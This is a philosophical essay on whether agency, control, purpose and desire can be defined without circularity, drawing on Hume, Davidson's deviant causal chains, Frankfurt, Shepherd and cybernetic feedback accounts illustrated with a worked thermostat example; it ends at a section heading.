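# Agency, control, purpose and desire: circular definitions and evolutionary explanations

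## Where definitions and reasons stop

Agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers say that a person walking down a hill to fetch water is an agent and a stone rolling down the same hill is not, but they disagree about what makes the difference. Most accounts appeal to some mixture of control, purpose and desire. Philosophers of mind and biology study agency, and economists encounter it when they ask where preferences come from. Much of the debate is about whether anybody can explain agency without using words that already mean much the same. A related debate is about whether evolution can explain why some creatures want things at all and why they want what they do.

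These rough definitions of the central terms are enough to start with. An agent is a system that acts, rather than one that things merely happen to. One thing controls another when it brings it to a certain state, or keeps it there, despite disturbances. A goal is the state a system directs its behaviour towards, whether or not it gets there. A purpose is what something is for, so a fence, a kidney and a person can each have one. A desire is a state that is satisfied when the world comes to match it, and that tends to move its owner to act. Motivation includes both desires and drives. A drive is an internal condition that triggers a response directly, without representing what the animal is to do or get. A preference is a ranking of options, which some theorists locate in the mind and others find only in the pattern of someone's choices.

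These definitions lean on words such as "acts", "directs" and "for", which are about as hard as the words they explain.

### The dictionary loop

Merriam-Webster's definitions of *purpose* are circular. One is "intention", which the dictionary defines as "what one intends to do or bring about", and to intend is "to have in mind as a purpose or goal". Another is "the aim or goal of a person". A *goal* is "the end toward which effort is directed", or an aim, and an *aim* is "a clearly directed intent or purpose". A usage note distinguishes nine such words, from *intention* to *objective*, by differences in effort and deliberateness, but it explains all nine as what someone intends to accomplish or attain.

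Loops are unavoidable in a finite dictionary that defines every word it uses. If you go from any word to a word in its definition, then to a word in that word's definition, and so on, you must eventually reach a word you have already visited. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) treated four English dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. They asked how many words a reader must learn by some other means in order to learn all the rest by look-up. Any set that contains at least one word from every loop is enough. For Merriam-Webster, the smallest set they found had 1,396 words, under 2 per cent of the 91,388 they analysed. The figure is approximate because they used only the first meaning of each word, ignored grammar, and could only get close to the minimum for so large a dictionary.

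A great many different sets of that size would work equally well. A reader who knows either *intend* or *purpose* can learn the other from the dictionary, and nothing in the circular definitions shows that either word is more basic. But a reader who knows neither can't learn both by looking them up. At least one has to be learned from experience, by trial and error with correction, as someone might learn *glee* by being shown a person who feels it and then a person who doesn't.

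The loop by itself proves little about agency, because a reader who started from *butter* and kept following definitions would also end up in a loop. The loop from *purpose* is unusual because it is so short and its key words lead only to other words about minds.

### Hume's chain of ends

Reasons can run out, as definitions can. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. He can give no reason for hating pain, and Hume calls the avoidance of pain an ultimate end. The man might instead say that he needs health for his work, that he works for money, and that money is a means to pleasure. Hume thinks it is absurd to ask why he wants pleasure.

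The exchange is the last of five arguments that reason alone cannot be the source of morals. Reason can tell the man which means lead to which ends, but no means would matter to him unless he wanted something for its own sake. Hume briefly dismisses an endless series of reasons as impossible. He does not discuss a circle of wants, though earlier in the appendix he ridicules his opponents for a different circle, in which they judge actions by a rule of right and then derive that rule from the moral relations of actions. A circle of wants would not solve the problem either. Suppose a man wanted health only to work, work only for the money, and money only to pay the doctors who keep him healthy. He would have a reason for each want given the others, but no reason not to drop all three.

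The argument establishes that some wants do not derive from further wants, but not that everybody's reasons stop at the same place. The man in Hume's example already has two stopping places, pain and pleasure, and another man's reasons might stop at his daughter's welfare.

Hume's chain of reasons differs from the dictionary's chain of definitions. The reader who circles through the dictionary does not know what a word means, while the man Hume questions knows what *pain* means but has no further reason to give. A better definition of pain would not supply one. His answers don't define desire either, because they keep using some form of "he desires" without explaining it.

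### Three outcomes and four responses

A chain of definitions or reasons can go on forever, circle back or stop. A finite vocabulary rules out an endless chain of definitions, so definitions must either circle back or stop, and philosophers have four main ways of dealing with this. They can accept a primitive term, which a theory uses without defining, and define the other terms from it. They can accept the circle and define several terms together by the role each plays in relation to the others; the best-known version pairs belief and desire. They can try to reduce purpose or wanting to non-mental facts, such as facts about feedback or natural selection. Or they can deny that such words have to name anything inside a system, and treat them as an observer's way of describing it.

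### The case for primitive terms

In *Agents*, a discussion of the basic categories that computer scientists need for representing knowledge, Sowa calls an agent an animate entity "capable of doing something on purpose". But purpose, in his scheme, is an intention of some agent, and he thinks the many senses of *do* all involve some agent causing some process to occur for some purpose. He concludes that nobody can give a self-contained definition of either *agent* or *purpose*.

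Sowa regards such circularity as normal for basic terms. A physicist can use Newton's equation F = ma to define force in terms of mass and acceleration, or equally well to define mass as F/a. Newton assumed that at least acceleration had an independent definition, as a matter of distances and durations, but according to Einstein's theory mass itself affects how space and time are structured. Sowa holds that laws or axioms fix the meaning of such concepts by relating them to one another.

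The comparison with F = ma is imperfect. Physicists combine that equation with other laws, such as those for gravity or springs, and with measurements of length and time, and the combination makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. The statements "an agent does things on purpose" and "a purpose is an agent's intention" together predict nothing. Sowa acknowledges that a formal definition of *agent* would need axioms for all the most general concepts, a task he describes, in a phrase of the philosopher Peirce, as a "labor for generations of analysts".

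As a shortcut, Sowa also suggests listing the capacities that something needs to act as an agent. The list comes from Aristotle: nutrition, perception, desire, locomotion, imagery and thought. Robots and programs can have counterparts of these, such as recharging a battery instead of eating. According to Sowa, a robot needs desire or something like it to determine its goals at every level. The shortcut avoids defining *agent* and *purpose* in terms of each other, but it relies on *desire*, which Sowa explains only as a preference for certain kinds of states.

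*Thought and purpose* (1969), a paper in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, ranks being, change, causation, action and purpose in order of decreasing generality. Everything has being, fewer things change, and each term can be understood only in terms of the one before it. Purpose therefore presupposes action, but action does not presuppose purpose, so there is no circle. The paper also argues that Hume failed to reduce causation to mere change, that countless attempts to reduce action to causation failed, and that attempts to reduce purpose to action look unpromising. These failures make it more cautious to treat such terms as primitive, but they don't show that no reduction will ever succeed. The paper also appeared before philosophers had worked out the main evolutionary accounts of purpose.

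Linguists have tried to find out by experiment where definitions stop. Goddard (2002), in *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages*, describes the method Anna Wierzbicka developed over thirty years. The linguist replaces a word with an exact paraphrase in simpler everyday words, then does the same with the words of the paraphrase, never using a word in its own explanation. If this works, there must be some words that nobody can paraphrase further, which Wierzbicka calls semantic primes. Her list had about sixty by 2002, including DO and WANT.

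The paraphrases treat doing and wanting as separate items. In Goddard's example, to watch something is to be doing something for some time because one thinks: when something happens in this place, I want to see it. To break a window is to do something to it, so that something happens to it and it is no longer one thing. The second paraphrase doesn't mention wanting, and a person can break a window by accident. On this analysis, doing something does not by definition include doing it for a purpose, whereas Sowa had made purpose part of the word's meaning.

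WANT has been on Wierzbicka's list of semantic primes since 1972, when she still expressed NOT through an element of not wanting. Goddard counts this long survival in its favour but admits that it cannot prove WANT is a prime, because one can only show that the apparent ways of breaking a prime down fail.

Wierzbicka also claims that every language has words for the same primes. In a 1994 collection of studies covering sixteen languages, only one of them European, linguists looked for 39 of the primes and found almost all of them in almost every language. But the candidates came from analyses of English and other European languages. Nobody had broken down the vocabulary of a non-European language such as Lao into its simplest meanings to find out which primes it would yield.

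The main objection concerns WANT itself. The linguist Khanina compared how 73 languages express wanting and found that the expressions usually have other meanings too, some modal and some related to thought and emotion. Some languages always express wanting together with something else, and she concluded that WANT is not a universal prime. Goddard and Wierzbicka replied in *'Want' is a lexical and conceptual universal* (2010) that she had decided in advance not to recognise words with several meanings, and had misunderstood what it takes for a word to express a prime. If a word may have several senses, wanting could be one sense of a word in every language. This could make the claim hard to refute, since an investigator who expects a separate sense of wanting will probably find one. Grammar provides a partial check, because the supposed sense should combine with the other primes in the ways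 the theory predicts.

Even if Wierzbicka is right on every point, the reductive response is still possible. Scientists may find out what wanting consists in even if speakers can't define *want* in simpler words, much as people used the word *water* competently long before chemists discovered what water is made of.

### Revising the whole net

Stopping at one word assumes that the related concepts are clear, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts in *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023). He wants concepts clear enough for designing an artificial mind aligned with human wanting, and he thinks the present ideas of value, intention, goal and trying are too confused for that. For example, someone trying to improve the concept of a decision might start with the statement "a decision is when an agent selects an action". To get anything new from it, they have to examine *agent* and *action* more closely,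 but each leads to further concepts that are just as confused, and the inquiry gets stuck. He argues that dropping the troublesome word does not help either, because its role tends to reappear under another name.

Benson-Tilsen proposes to question all the relevant concepts together. For each concept, the inquirer collects examples, intuitions and any existing formal versions, notes the statements the concept should make true, and looks for inconsistencies. Work on *action* stops once the concept is good enough to help with *decision*, well before a final definition. In this approach, no direction of explanation is more fundamental throughout the network of concepts, so there is no reason to search for a single primitive. This goes further than Sowa's axioms, which keep the familiar terms and relate them to one another, because Benson-Tilsen expects some of the terms to be split or replaced.

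He describes the method as unsophisticated and untested, and he worries that people without a good way to reject bad ideas will produce many ideas with the same mistakes. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where he reposted the essay, thought the method covered too many concepts. The commenter argued that logic, probability and physics already have mature theories, so the effort should go into confusing concepts such as agency and value. That is sensible advice about where to begin, but it doesn't resolve the gridlock, because people explain the confusing concepts in terms of each other.

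### Causes behind the last reason

Hume's man has no reason for hating pain, but his hatred of it has a cause. Biologists distinguish proximate from ultimate explanations of such a trait. A proximate explanation describes how the trait works in the living individual. In this case, injury excites nerve endings, signals travel to the brain, and the man feels something he wants to stop. An ultimate explanation describes why the trait evolved. Animals that found injury unpleasant guarded their wounds and avoided whatever had hurt them, so they had greater fitness (expected reproductive success) than animals that did not mind injury. The two explanations are compatible, and a full account of pain needs both. "Ultimate" here is unrelated to Hume's ultimate ends, which are the last items in a person's own reasons.

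If we say that the man in Hume's example hates pain because hating it helped his ancestors to reproduce, we are using "because" in a different sense from the one in Hume's chain. Each link in that chain was something the man wanted, and he wanted the thing before it for its sake. He need not want his ancestors to have reproduced, and he may never have heard of natural selection. If he learned that exercise did nothing for his health, and health was his only reason for exercising, he would stop. But if he learned that a toothache at the age of seventy would make no difference to the number of his descendants, he would hate the toothache as much as before. He might want descendants and put up with pain for their sake, but then they would be among his ends because he wanted them.

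Hume allowed for a cause of this kind. At the end of the appendix, he traces the standard of taste, by which people feel pleasure and pain, approval and blame, to the "internal frame and constitution of animals", and traces that to the Supreme Will that gave each being its nature. He does not offer either as an answer the man could give when asked why he hates pain. Replacing the Supreme Will with natural selection in this account would not give the man any further reason for hating pain.

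## The climber who lets go: defining action by desire and control

The man Hume questioned exercises because he wants to stay healthy. This desire gives him a reason to exercise, and according to the causal theory of action it also causes him to do so. Donald Davidson made this theory the standard one with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). In the theory's simplest form, a bodily movement is an action if it is caused by a desire for some result and a belief that the movement will bring that result about. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes that flipping the switch will give her light. A stone's rolling is not an action, because a stone has no desires or beliefs.

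Davidson brought in causation because people often have more reasons than they act on. Suppose the woman would also enjoy annoying her brother, and knows the light will wake him. Both desires fit what she does, but she may have flipped the switch only because she wanted to read. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought only causation could explain the difference. On his view, the desire she acted on is the one that caused her to flip the switch.

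The theory would also avoid the circularity in Sowa's definitions of agent and purpose. It explains action by desires, beliefs and causes, none of which obviously presupposes action. It leaves desire unexplained, but that is better than leaving several terms unexplained.

### The slack grip

Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson described a case that the simple theory gets wrong. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He never chooses to let go, and he does not do it intentionally. Yet his desire and belief cause the movement they gave him reason to make. Philosophers use the term "deviant causal chain" for this kind of route from a mental state to a result that fits it.

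Requiring an intention as well doesn't fix the definition, because an intention can unnerve someone too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers of action now think intentions are something over and above desires and beliefs, so the requirement would exclude Davidson's climber, who never formed one. However, Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, retells a case from Alfred Mele in which a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract someone, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. Similarly, if the climber decides to let go and the decision makes his hands go slack before he can carry it out, he still doesn't let go intentionally.

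A causal chain can also go wrong after the body has moved. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman acted, since he fired the gun, and the only doubt is whether he killed his enemy intentionally. The climber is a bigger problem for a definition of action because the movement of his hands was not an action.

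Davidson responded that the desire and belief must cause the movement "in the right way". If this means the way desires cause actions, the definition of action uses the word it was meant to define. If it means a way that leaves the movement under the climber's control, we need to know what control is. Davidson thought trying to specify the right way was hopeless and even harmful, and Keil defends his pessimism in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*.

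Alvin Goldman was less worried, because he thought scientists would find the right way by studying the processes characteristic of intentional action. More recently, Wayne Wu has proposed a process in which an intention directs attention, and attention links one of many possible targets to one of many possible responses. But Wu requires the link to be "appropriate", and Shepherd objects that attention can misfire just as intention can. Even with a complete description of the climber's nervous system, we would still need a standard for deciding which causal routes from his desire to his hand's movement were the right ones.

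### Matching, sensitivity and guidance

One possible standard is that what happens must match the agent's plan. Myles Brand described a plan as a set of steps, the order in which they depend on one another, and the goals they serve. Two people who follow the same recipe have different plans if one wants a cake and the other wants to test the recipe. This standard rules out the gunman's case, because the pigs were not part of his plan. It also rules out the climber's slip if he had planned to shout a warning and then open his fingers. But if he planned only to let go of the rope, the slip matches his plan perfectly, and the standard fails to rule it out.

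Defining control as matching a plan also overstates how much control Frankie has. Frankie, a hopeless batter in one of Shepherd's examples, shuts his eyes, swings with the intention of hitting a home run, and hits the first of his life. The result fits his plan, but he has hardly any control over it. We could require the match to come about non-deviantly, but then, as Shepherd admits, we would be saying that someone exercises control when he matches his plan in a controlled way.

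John Bishop proposed a sensitivity test, by which an agent exercises control if his behaviour would have changed to match a wide enough range of different intentions. The test correctly rules out the climber, because his nerves would have made him drop the rope even if he had intended to lower the man gently or to let go with only his left hand. The test is itself a proposed definition of control, so it doesn't leave the word undefined.

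Some actions are insensitive to changes in intention. A baseball pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds might have moved it at the same speed had he aimed for 69 or 71. A looser test, which compares ranges of intention with ranges of behaviour, can still count his throw as an action. Erasmus Mayr's example of two ear-wigglers is harder. One man can wiggle his ears, but only in one way. The other has no such ability, but on one occasion his intention to wiggle them happens to make them twitch. Neither man's ears would have moved without the intention, and neither man could have produced a different wiggle by intending one. The test therefore can't distinguish the two cases, although only the man with the ability acts. Shepherd replies that the first man could do it again and the second probably couldn't. This reply is sensible, but it changes the test from sensitivity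 to reliability.

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt objected that causal theories distinguish actions from mere movements by their histories, as if the two might be just alike while they were happening. He held that in an action, the agent guides the movement as it happens. Behaviour is purposive, in his sense, when its course adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise throw it off, but purposive behaviour is not always action. As Carter notes in discussing the paper, the pupil of an eye makes a purposive movement when it widens in fading light, but the person does not guide it.

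A person can guide a movement without doing anything. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene more or less effectively. His guidance therefore does not depend on an earlier desire having caused the coasting.

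Guidance isn't limited to people, either. A spider walking along the ground moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider doesn't move them. Frankfurt thought this was the same contrast as the one between a man raising his arm and his arm going up. If so, an explanation of the contrast shouldn't rely on faculties or concepts that don't apply to spiders, such as deliberate choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes the spider as directly controlling its legs, in movements that have a purpose for the spider. A causal theorist might reply that spiders do have intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a set of lecture notes on Frankfurt's argument, raises this possibility and cites research on spider cognition. But the argument requires only one creature that moves itself and has no intentions, so a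 simpler animal might serve as the example if spiders turn out to have them.

Frankfurt's account classifies the climber correctly, because his hands are slipping and he is in no position to stop them. Suppose instead that he noticed the first slip and could still have tightened his grip, but was glad enough of the accident to let it continue. He would then be much like the coasting driver, and he could not honestly say that the rope merely slipped from his hands.

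Some cases fit Frankfurt's account less well. A woman can hold her breath or change its rhythm whenever she likes, so her breathing while she reads seems to be under her guidance, yet it is hardly something she sets out to do. And some actions have parts that are too fast to correct once they have begun, such as the final flick of a dart player's wrist. The account also relies on the word "agent", which is one of the words that need explaining. Engineers can describe compensation for disturbances as feedback, but the pupil of the eye compensates too, so to exclude it Frankfurt has to distinguish guidance by an agent from guidance by a mechanism inside one.

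Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, nonetheless returns to Frankfurt's idea of guidance. He thinks deviant causal chains are a symptom of a basic fault in causal theories, and that philosophers should develop guidance as an alternative rather than keep patching those theories.

### Defining control by success

Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, complained that no general account of control existed, even though control is important to every theory of agency. The account in his later book begins with the difference between luck and skill. If someone does something that looks lucky, we wonder whether they could do it again.

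Shepherd first defines control. Across a large, well-chosen set of circumstances in which an agent acts on a plan, his control is the proportion in which his behaviour matches the plan to a given degree. Bill, a darts player, aims at the bullseye 100 times and hits it 11 times, so his control over hitting it is 0.11. He gets within one inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control over those looser results is 0.46 and 0.82. Noise or tiredness might change these figures. Shepherd sees no need to average the figures from different conditions into one true level of control, because the average would hide what makes Bill better or worse.

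To decide whether an agent exercised control on a particular occasion, he starts from the actual situation, including how anxious and rested the agent is, and considers how it might have varied. The plan causes the behaviour non-deviantly if three conditions hold. The plan must be among the causes, the degree of match between plan and behaviour must be normal for this agent in such situations, and the causal route actually taken must usually lead to that degree of match. Frankie's home run fails this test because a ball pitched slightly faster or higher would have gone past him. The climber's letting go fails too, if we assume that fright has unpredictable effects and that on another day the same fright would have made him clutch the rope.

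But Sarah Paul points out in *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (Frost, Paul and Shepherd, 2021) that dropping a rope or spilling a drink is so easy that a single tremor will nearly always do it. The route through the nerves is then reliable, so Shepherd's definition seems to count the climber's slip as non-deviant. Shepherd accepts the general point. His book describes an angel balanced on the head of a pin who intends to fall, and whose intentions produce random movements, any of which will tip it off. He thinks the angel's fall is non-deviant, because success is sometimes just easy. The climber and the drink-spiller strike us as different, he says, because we tacitly compare the jittery movement with a more controlled one that the agent may have planned. If the plan includes no particular manner of letting go, the tremor doesn't deviate from it.

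I don't think this answers Paul's worry. Imagine a climber who takes fright whenever he decides to let go of anything heavy, so that his hands always go slack before he can open them. The release is perfectly reliable, but it still seems to be something that happens to him rather than something he does. Paul's diagnosis is that the decision moves his hands by frightening him, when it should move them by specifying what to do. Shepherd could use this diagnosis, since he says early in the book that a plan must move the agent towards the goal partly because its content sets out a way to get there. But he later denies that non-deviance depends on an explanatory link between content and behaviour. If he relies on that link to exclude the frightened climber, he is no longer explaining non-deviance by reliability alone. Another option would be to ask which route from decision to movement natural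 selection favoured, but Shepherd's definition doesn't appeal to evolutionary history.

Kim Frost raises the opposite objection, using actions that succeed against the odds. A man with late-stage Parkinson's disease fires jerkily into a dark room, hoping his victim is there, and kills him. The man could not reliably repeat this, yet Frost thinks we should call it intentional murder. Shepherd replies that moral judgements should not settle what counts as intentional, and that people may be fully responsible for things they did not strictly do intentionally. This reply is defensible, but it makes his notion of intentional action narrower than the one most people and most courts use.

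The definition doesn't use *control* or *action* to explain control. Lucy O'Brien suspects that any such definition is circular, because what an agent intends is usually an action, such as raising an arm. Shepherd answers that a plan's content can be getting an object or producing a pattern of behaviour, without any mention of action. He does rely on goals, since a plan must set one, and on the idea that the plan belongs to the agent and not to a subsystem such as the early visual system. He says he relies on an intuitive understanding of that distinction. Scott Sehon has accused a related account by Jesús Aguilar of covertly assuming purposes in its appeal to reliability. Shepherd can reply that he measures reliability against a plan the agent already has, but this explains control in terms of goals and leaves the goals unexplained.

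### Refusing to reduce action

Some philosophers conclude that action cannot be defined in terms of movements, mental states and causes. Agent-causation theorists, among them Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and Roderick Chisholm in the twentieth, hold that when someone acts, the person causes something, and that this cannot be reduced to a state or event inside the person causing it. On this view, the climber did not act, because fright, rather than the climber, loosened the grip. They object that in the causal theory, desires make the hand move and the person is merely the place where this happens. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* calls this the problem of disappearing agents.

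Agent causation classifies the climber's case correctly, but mostly by restating the answer. If we are unsure whether a trembling man let go on purpose, it doesn't help to ask whether he or his fright was the cause. People also aren't the only things that cause changes. John Hyman holds that a substance acts whenever it causes a change, so the sun acts when it warms our skin. On that view, we still need to explain what the climber can do that the sun can't.

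According to G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. The question doesn't apply if the person didn't know what he was doing, or found out only by observing it. A climber who lets go on purpose doesn't have to discover that the rope is slipping, as the frightened climber does. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that Anscombe's account does more justice to Frankfurt's claim that actions and mere movements differ in themselves than the existing guidance theories do.

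Followers of Anscombe also doubt that actions are ultimately made up of mere movements. Michael Thompson imagines a man pushing an object. He pushes it to the halfway point because he is pushing it to the end, to the quarter point because he is pushing it to halfway, and so on. However short a stretch of the push we consider, he does it in order to complete a longer one. Douglas Lavin argues that the causal theory needs a part of the action without this structure, to which it can attach a mental cause. Shepherd replies that human plans don't represent all those points, so the man doesn't pass each of them intentionally. He adds that a causal theorist can leave some aims in the description anyway. The second reply is fair, but accepting it means giving up on explaining action without mentioning aims.

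Being able to answer "Why?" cannot be what makes something an agent, because a spider can't answer it, and Anscombe herself thought that a cat stalking a bird has an intention it cannot express. But causal theorists have not produced a definition that handles every case like the frightened climber's without relying on some notion of aim or agent.

All sides agree that the climber did not act, although he had a desire to be rid of the weight, a true belief about how to do it and, in the altered story, a decision to let go. He lacked control of his hands. A stronger desire would not have made letting go an action, and might only have made him shake harder. But if control is to explain agency without assuming it, we must be able to make sense of control in things that have no desires or plans.

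## The room thermostat: defining control by feedback

A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and few people think it has desires or plans. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback, quotes a 1624 description of an early example, a furnace by the inventor Cornelis Drebbel that would keep a fire at any desired heat. A modern thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting, and turns the heating up or down to reduce the difference. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error. If control is no more than this, a theory of agency can use the word "control" without assuming an agent.

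The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow went further and used feedback to explain purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they proposed that the most interesting kind of purposeful behaviour is corrected by the difference between a thing's present state and its goal. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

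### Torpedoes, clocks and snakes

They define behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, whatever goes on inside it. They then classify behaviour using four questions, each of which applies only if the answer to the previous one was yes.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| May we interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: lifting a glass to drink | Random |
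| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour on the way? | Feedback, or "teleological": a target-seeking torpedo | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object anticipate where its target will be? | Predictive: a cat running to head off a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order predictive behaviour, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

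A goal, in this scheme, is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A clock has no goal in this sense because its hands move towards no final condition, although they move in an orderly way and the clock's maker had a purpose. A target-seeking torpedo does have a goal. If the target ship turns, the signals reaching the torpedo change, and the torpedo turns too.

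The proposal had some support from medicine. A machine that overcorrects its errors swings further each time and misses its target. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared this with a patient who has damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Unlike Sowa's paired definitions of agent and purpose, this suggestion can be tested. But it supports the view that people use feedback to carry out their purposes, not the view that having a purpose consists in feedback, since the patient still means to drink when his feedback fails.

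"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that "may be interpreted" is vague. It defends the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. A man who decides to drink chooses that goal, and the particular muscle contractions follow automatically. The paper's confidence that purposes exist therefore comes from people's knowledge of what they intend.

### Two rooms at 18.5 °C

Suppose the air outside is at 5 °C, and a room cools by 0.1 degrees an hour for each degree by which it is warmer than the air. A heater with a setting of 20 °C warms the room by 0.9 degrees an hour for each degree by which the room falls short. If T is the temperature of the room, it changes each hour at the rate

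0.1 × (5 − T) + 0.9 × (20 − T).

The temperature settles where this rate is zero, which is at

T = (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 20) / (0.1 + 0.9) = 18.5 °C.

At that point the heater adds 1.35 degrees an hour and the room loses the same amount. The room never reaches 20 °C, because this type of heater gives out heat only while there is an error. (Engineers can remove the shortfall by making the heater respond to both the size and the duration of the error.) We therefore can't define the goal of a control system as the state in which it comes to rest.

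The heater counteracts disturbances well. If the outside temperature drops by ten degrees, to −5 °C, the room settles at 17.5 °C, only one degree lower, whereas an unheated room would eventually cool by the full ten. If someone airs the room and it cools by four degrees, it is about a degree and a half below its resting temperature after one hour and about half a degree below after two.

A second room has no heater but shares a thin wall with a neighbour's flat, which a hot spring under the floor keeps at 20 °C. Heat coming through the wall warms the room by 0.9 degrees an hour for each degree of difference between the two. The room's temperature follows exactly the same equation as the first room's, so it also settles at 18.5 °C, drops to 17.5 °C in the same cold spell, and recovers from an airing just as fast. But nothing seems to control this room's temperature, whereas the thermostat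 controls the first room's.

An obvious difference is that the heater has a thermometer. The wall also responds to the temperature, since heat comes through faster when the room is colder, so responding to temperature is not enough to make something a sensor. A thermometer can also be wrong. If a lamp beside the thermostat makes it read two degrees too high, the heater puts out less heat and the room settles at 16.7 °C. No such error is possible with the wall, because the heat passing through it depends directly on the temperatures on its two sides. An engineer could find this difference by experiment, without asking what anybody wants. But the reading is "too high" only if the thermometer is for measuring the room, since it is accurate for the air next to the lamp.

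Another difference is that the heater has its own energy supply, while the wall only passes heat on. Rosenblueth and his co-authors could exclude the wall as passive. But a star also supplies its own energy and has negative feedback. If fusion in its core slows down, the core contracts and heats up, which speeds the fusion up again. Astronomers don't say that the star has a goal. The energy test also excludes too much. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a soaring bird as passive, even though they say such an object "may control energy which remains external to it". Since they count only active behaviour as purposeful, a buzzard circling in warm air to gain height would not count as purposeful unless it flapped its wings.

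Somebody designed the heater to keep the room at a chosen temperature, but a designer's intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An architect might have made the wall thin so that the warm flat would heat the cold one, and the wall still wouldn't control anything. A human body keeps its temperature steady, though no engineer planned it. And if the heater gets its goal from its designer's intention, we have explained a machine's purpose by a person's purpose, which is harder to explain.

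### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to the 1943 paper from its first definition onwards. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that a perfectly still object surrounded by moving ones would count as behaving, because it changes relative to its surroundings. He also complained that the paper never defines "correlation", which he took to mean that two things stand in some mutual relation. This is a very weak condition. A firework that flies up under its own power and comes down in a pond meets it, because the firework ends in a definite spatial relation to the pond, but landing there was not its goal.

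Taylor restated negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. He presented this as the same idea, but his version leaves out the goal, and the thin wall satisfies it. Heat coming through the wall warms the room, and the warmer room slows the flow of heat. Feedback without a goal is easy to define in physical terms and is very common. The 1943 paper's account requires feedback about an error, which can exist only if there is already something the object should reach.

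In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the paper. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they asked readers to consider a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical controls guided it instead of a human driver.

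It makes very little difference to the man on the road, who can predict the car's movements in the same way and should jump in the same direction. But Rosenblueth and Wiener's description of the case already includes the purpose. A car might follow a man to film him, and as long as he stays ahead of it, its path could match that of a car trying to kill him. To tell the two apart, we would have to know what the car would do on reaching him, or what its driver or designer intended.

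They also rebuked Taylor for attacking their account without offering one of his own. Taylor accepted the rebuke but denied that the omission weakened his criticisms. In a rejoinder, he explained purposeful behaviour by an agent's desire for something and belief that the behaviour would bring it about. He allowed both to be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor's account is close to Davidson's causal theory, published thirteen years later, and like that theory it leaves desire unexplained. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a lifeless thing's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes, which raises the question of whether goals are ever more than an observer's way of describing behaviour.

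### The empty mousehole

In 1959 another philosopher, Israel Scheffler, pressed the problem of absent goals. A cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. No mouse sends the cat any signals, and the wait can't end in a correlation between the cat and a mouse. Yet this cat is waiting for a mouse as much as a cat at an occupied hole is.

A defender of the feedback account can't show that the cat's goal is a mouse by pointing out that it would pounce if one came out, because it would probably also pounce on a vole or a piece of string, and it isn't waiting for string. We would more naturally say that the cat expects a mouse and wants one. That may be true, but it explains the goal by the kind of mental state that feedback was supposed to make unnecessary.

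The thermostat example handles absent goals better than the torpedo example does. Even if the room never reaches 20 °C, the setting is physically present in the position of a dial. The psychologist William Powers, who complained in the late 1970s that the expected cybernetic revolution in psychology had still not started, defined control as bringing variables to predetermined states and actively maintaining them there against disturbance (Powers, 1978). This definition doesn't require the target to exist anywhere in the surroundings, so a state that nothing has yet reached can be a goal.

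The definition requires something to predetermine the state. Identifying the setting by its effects, as the temperature at which the heater stops correcting, doesn't distinguish the heater from the neighbour's wall. The heater stops at 20 °C, which is its setting, but heat also stops coming through the wall at 20 °C, and the wall has no setting.

### Persistence, plasticity and a falling rock

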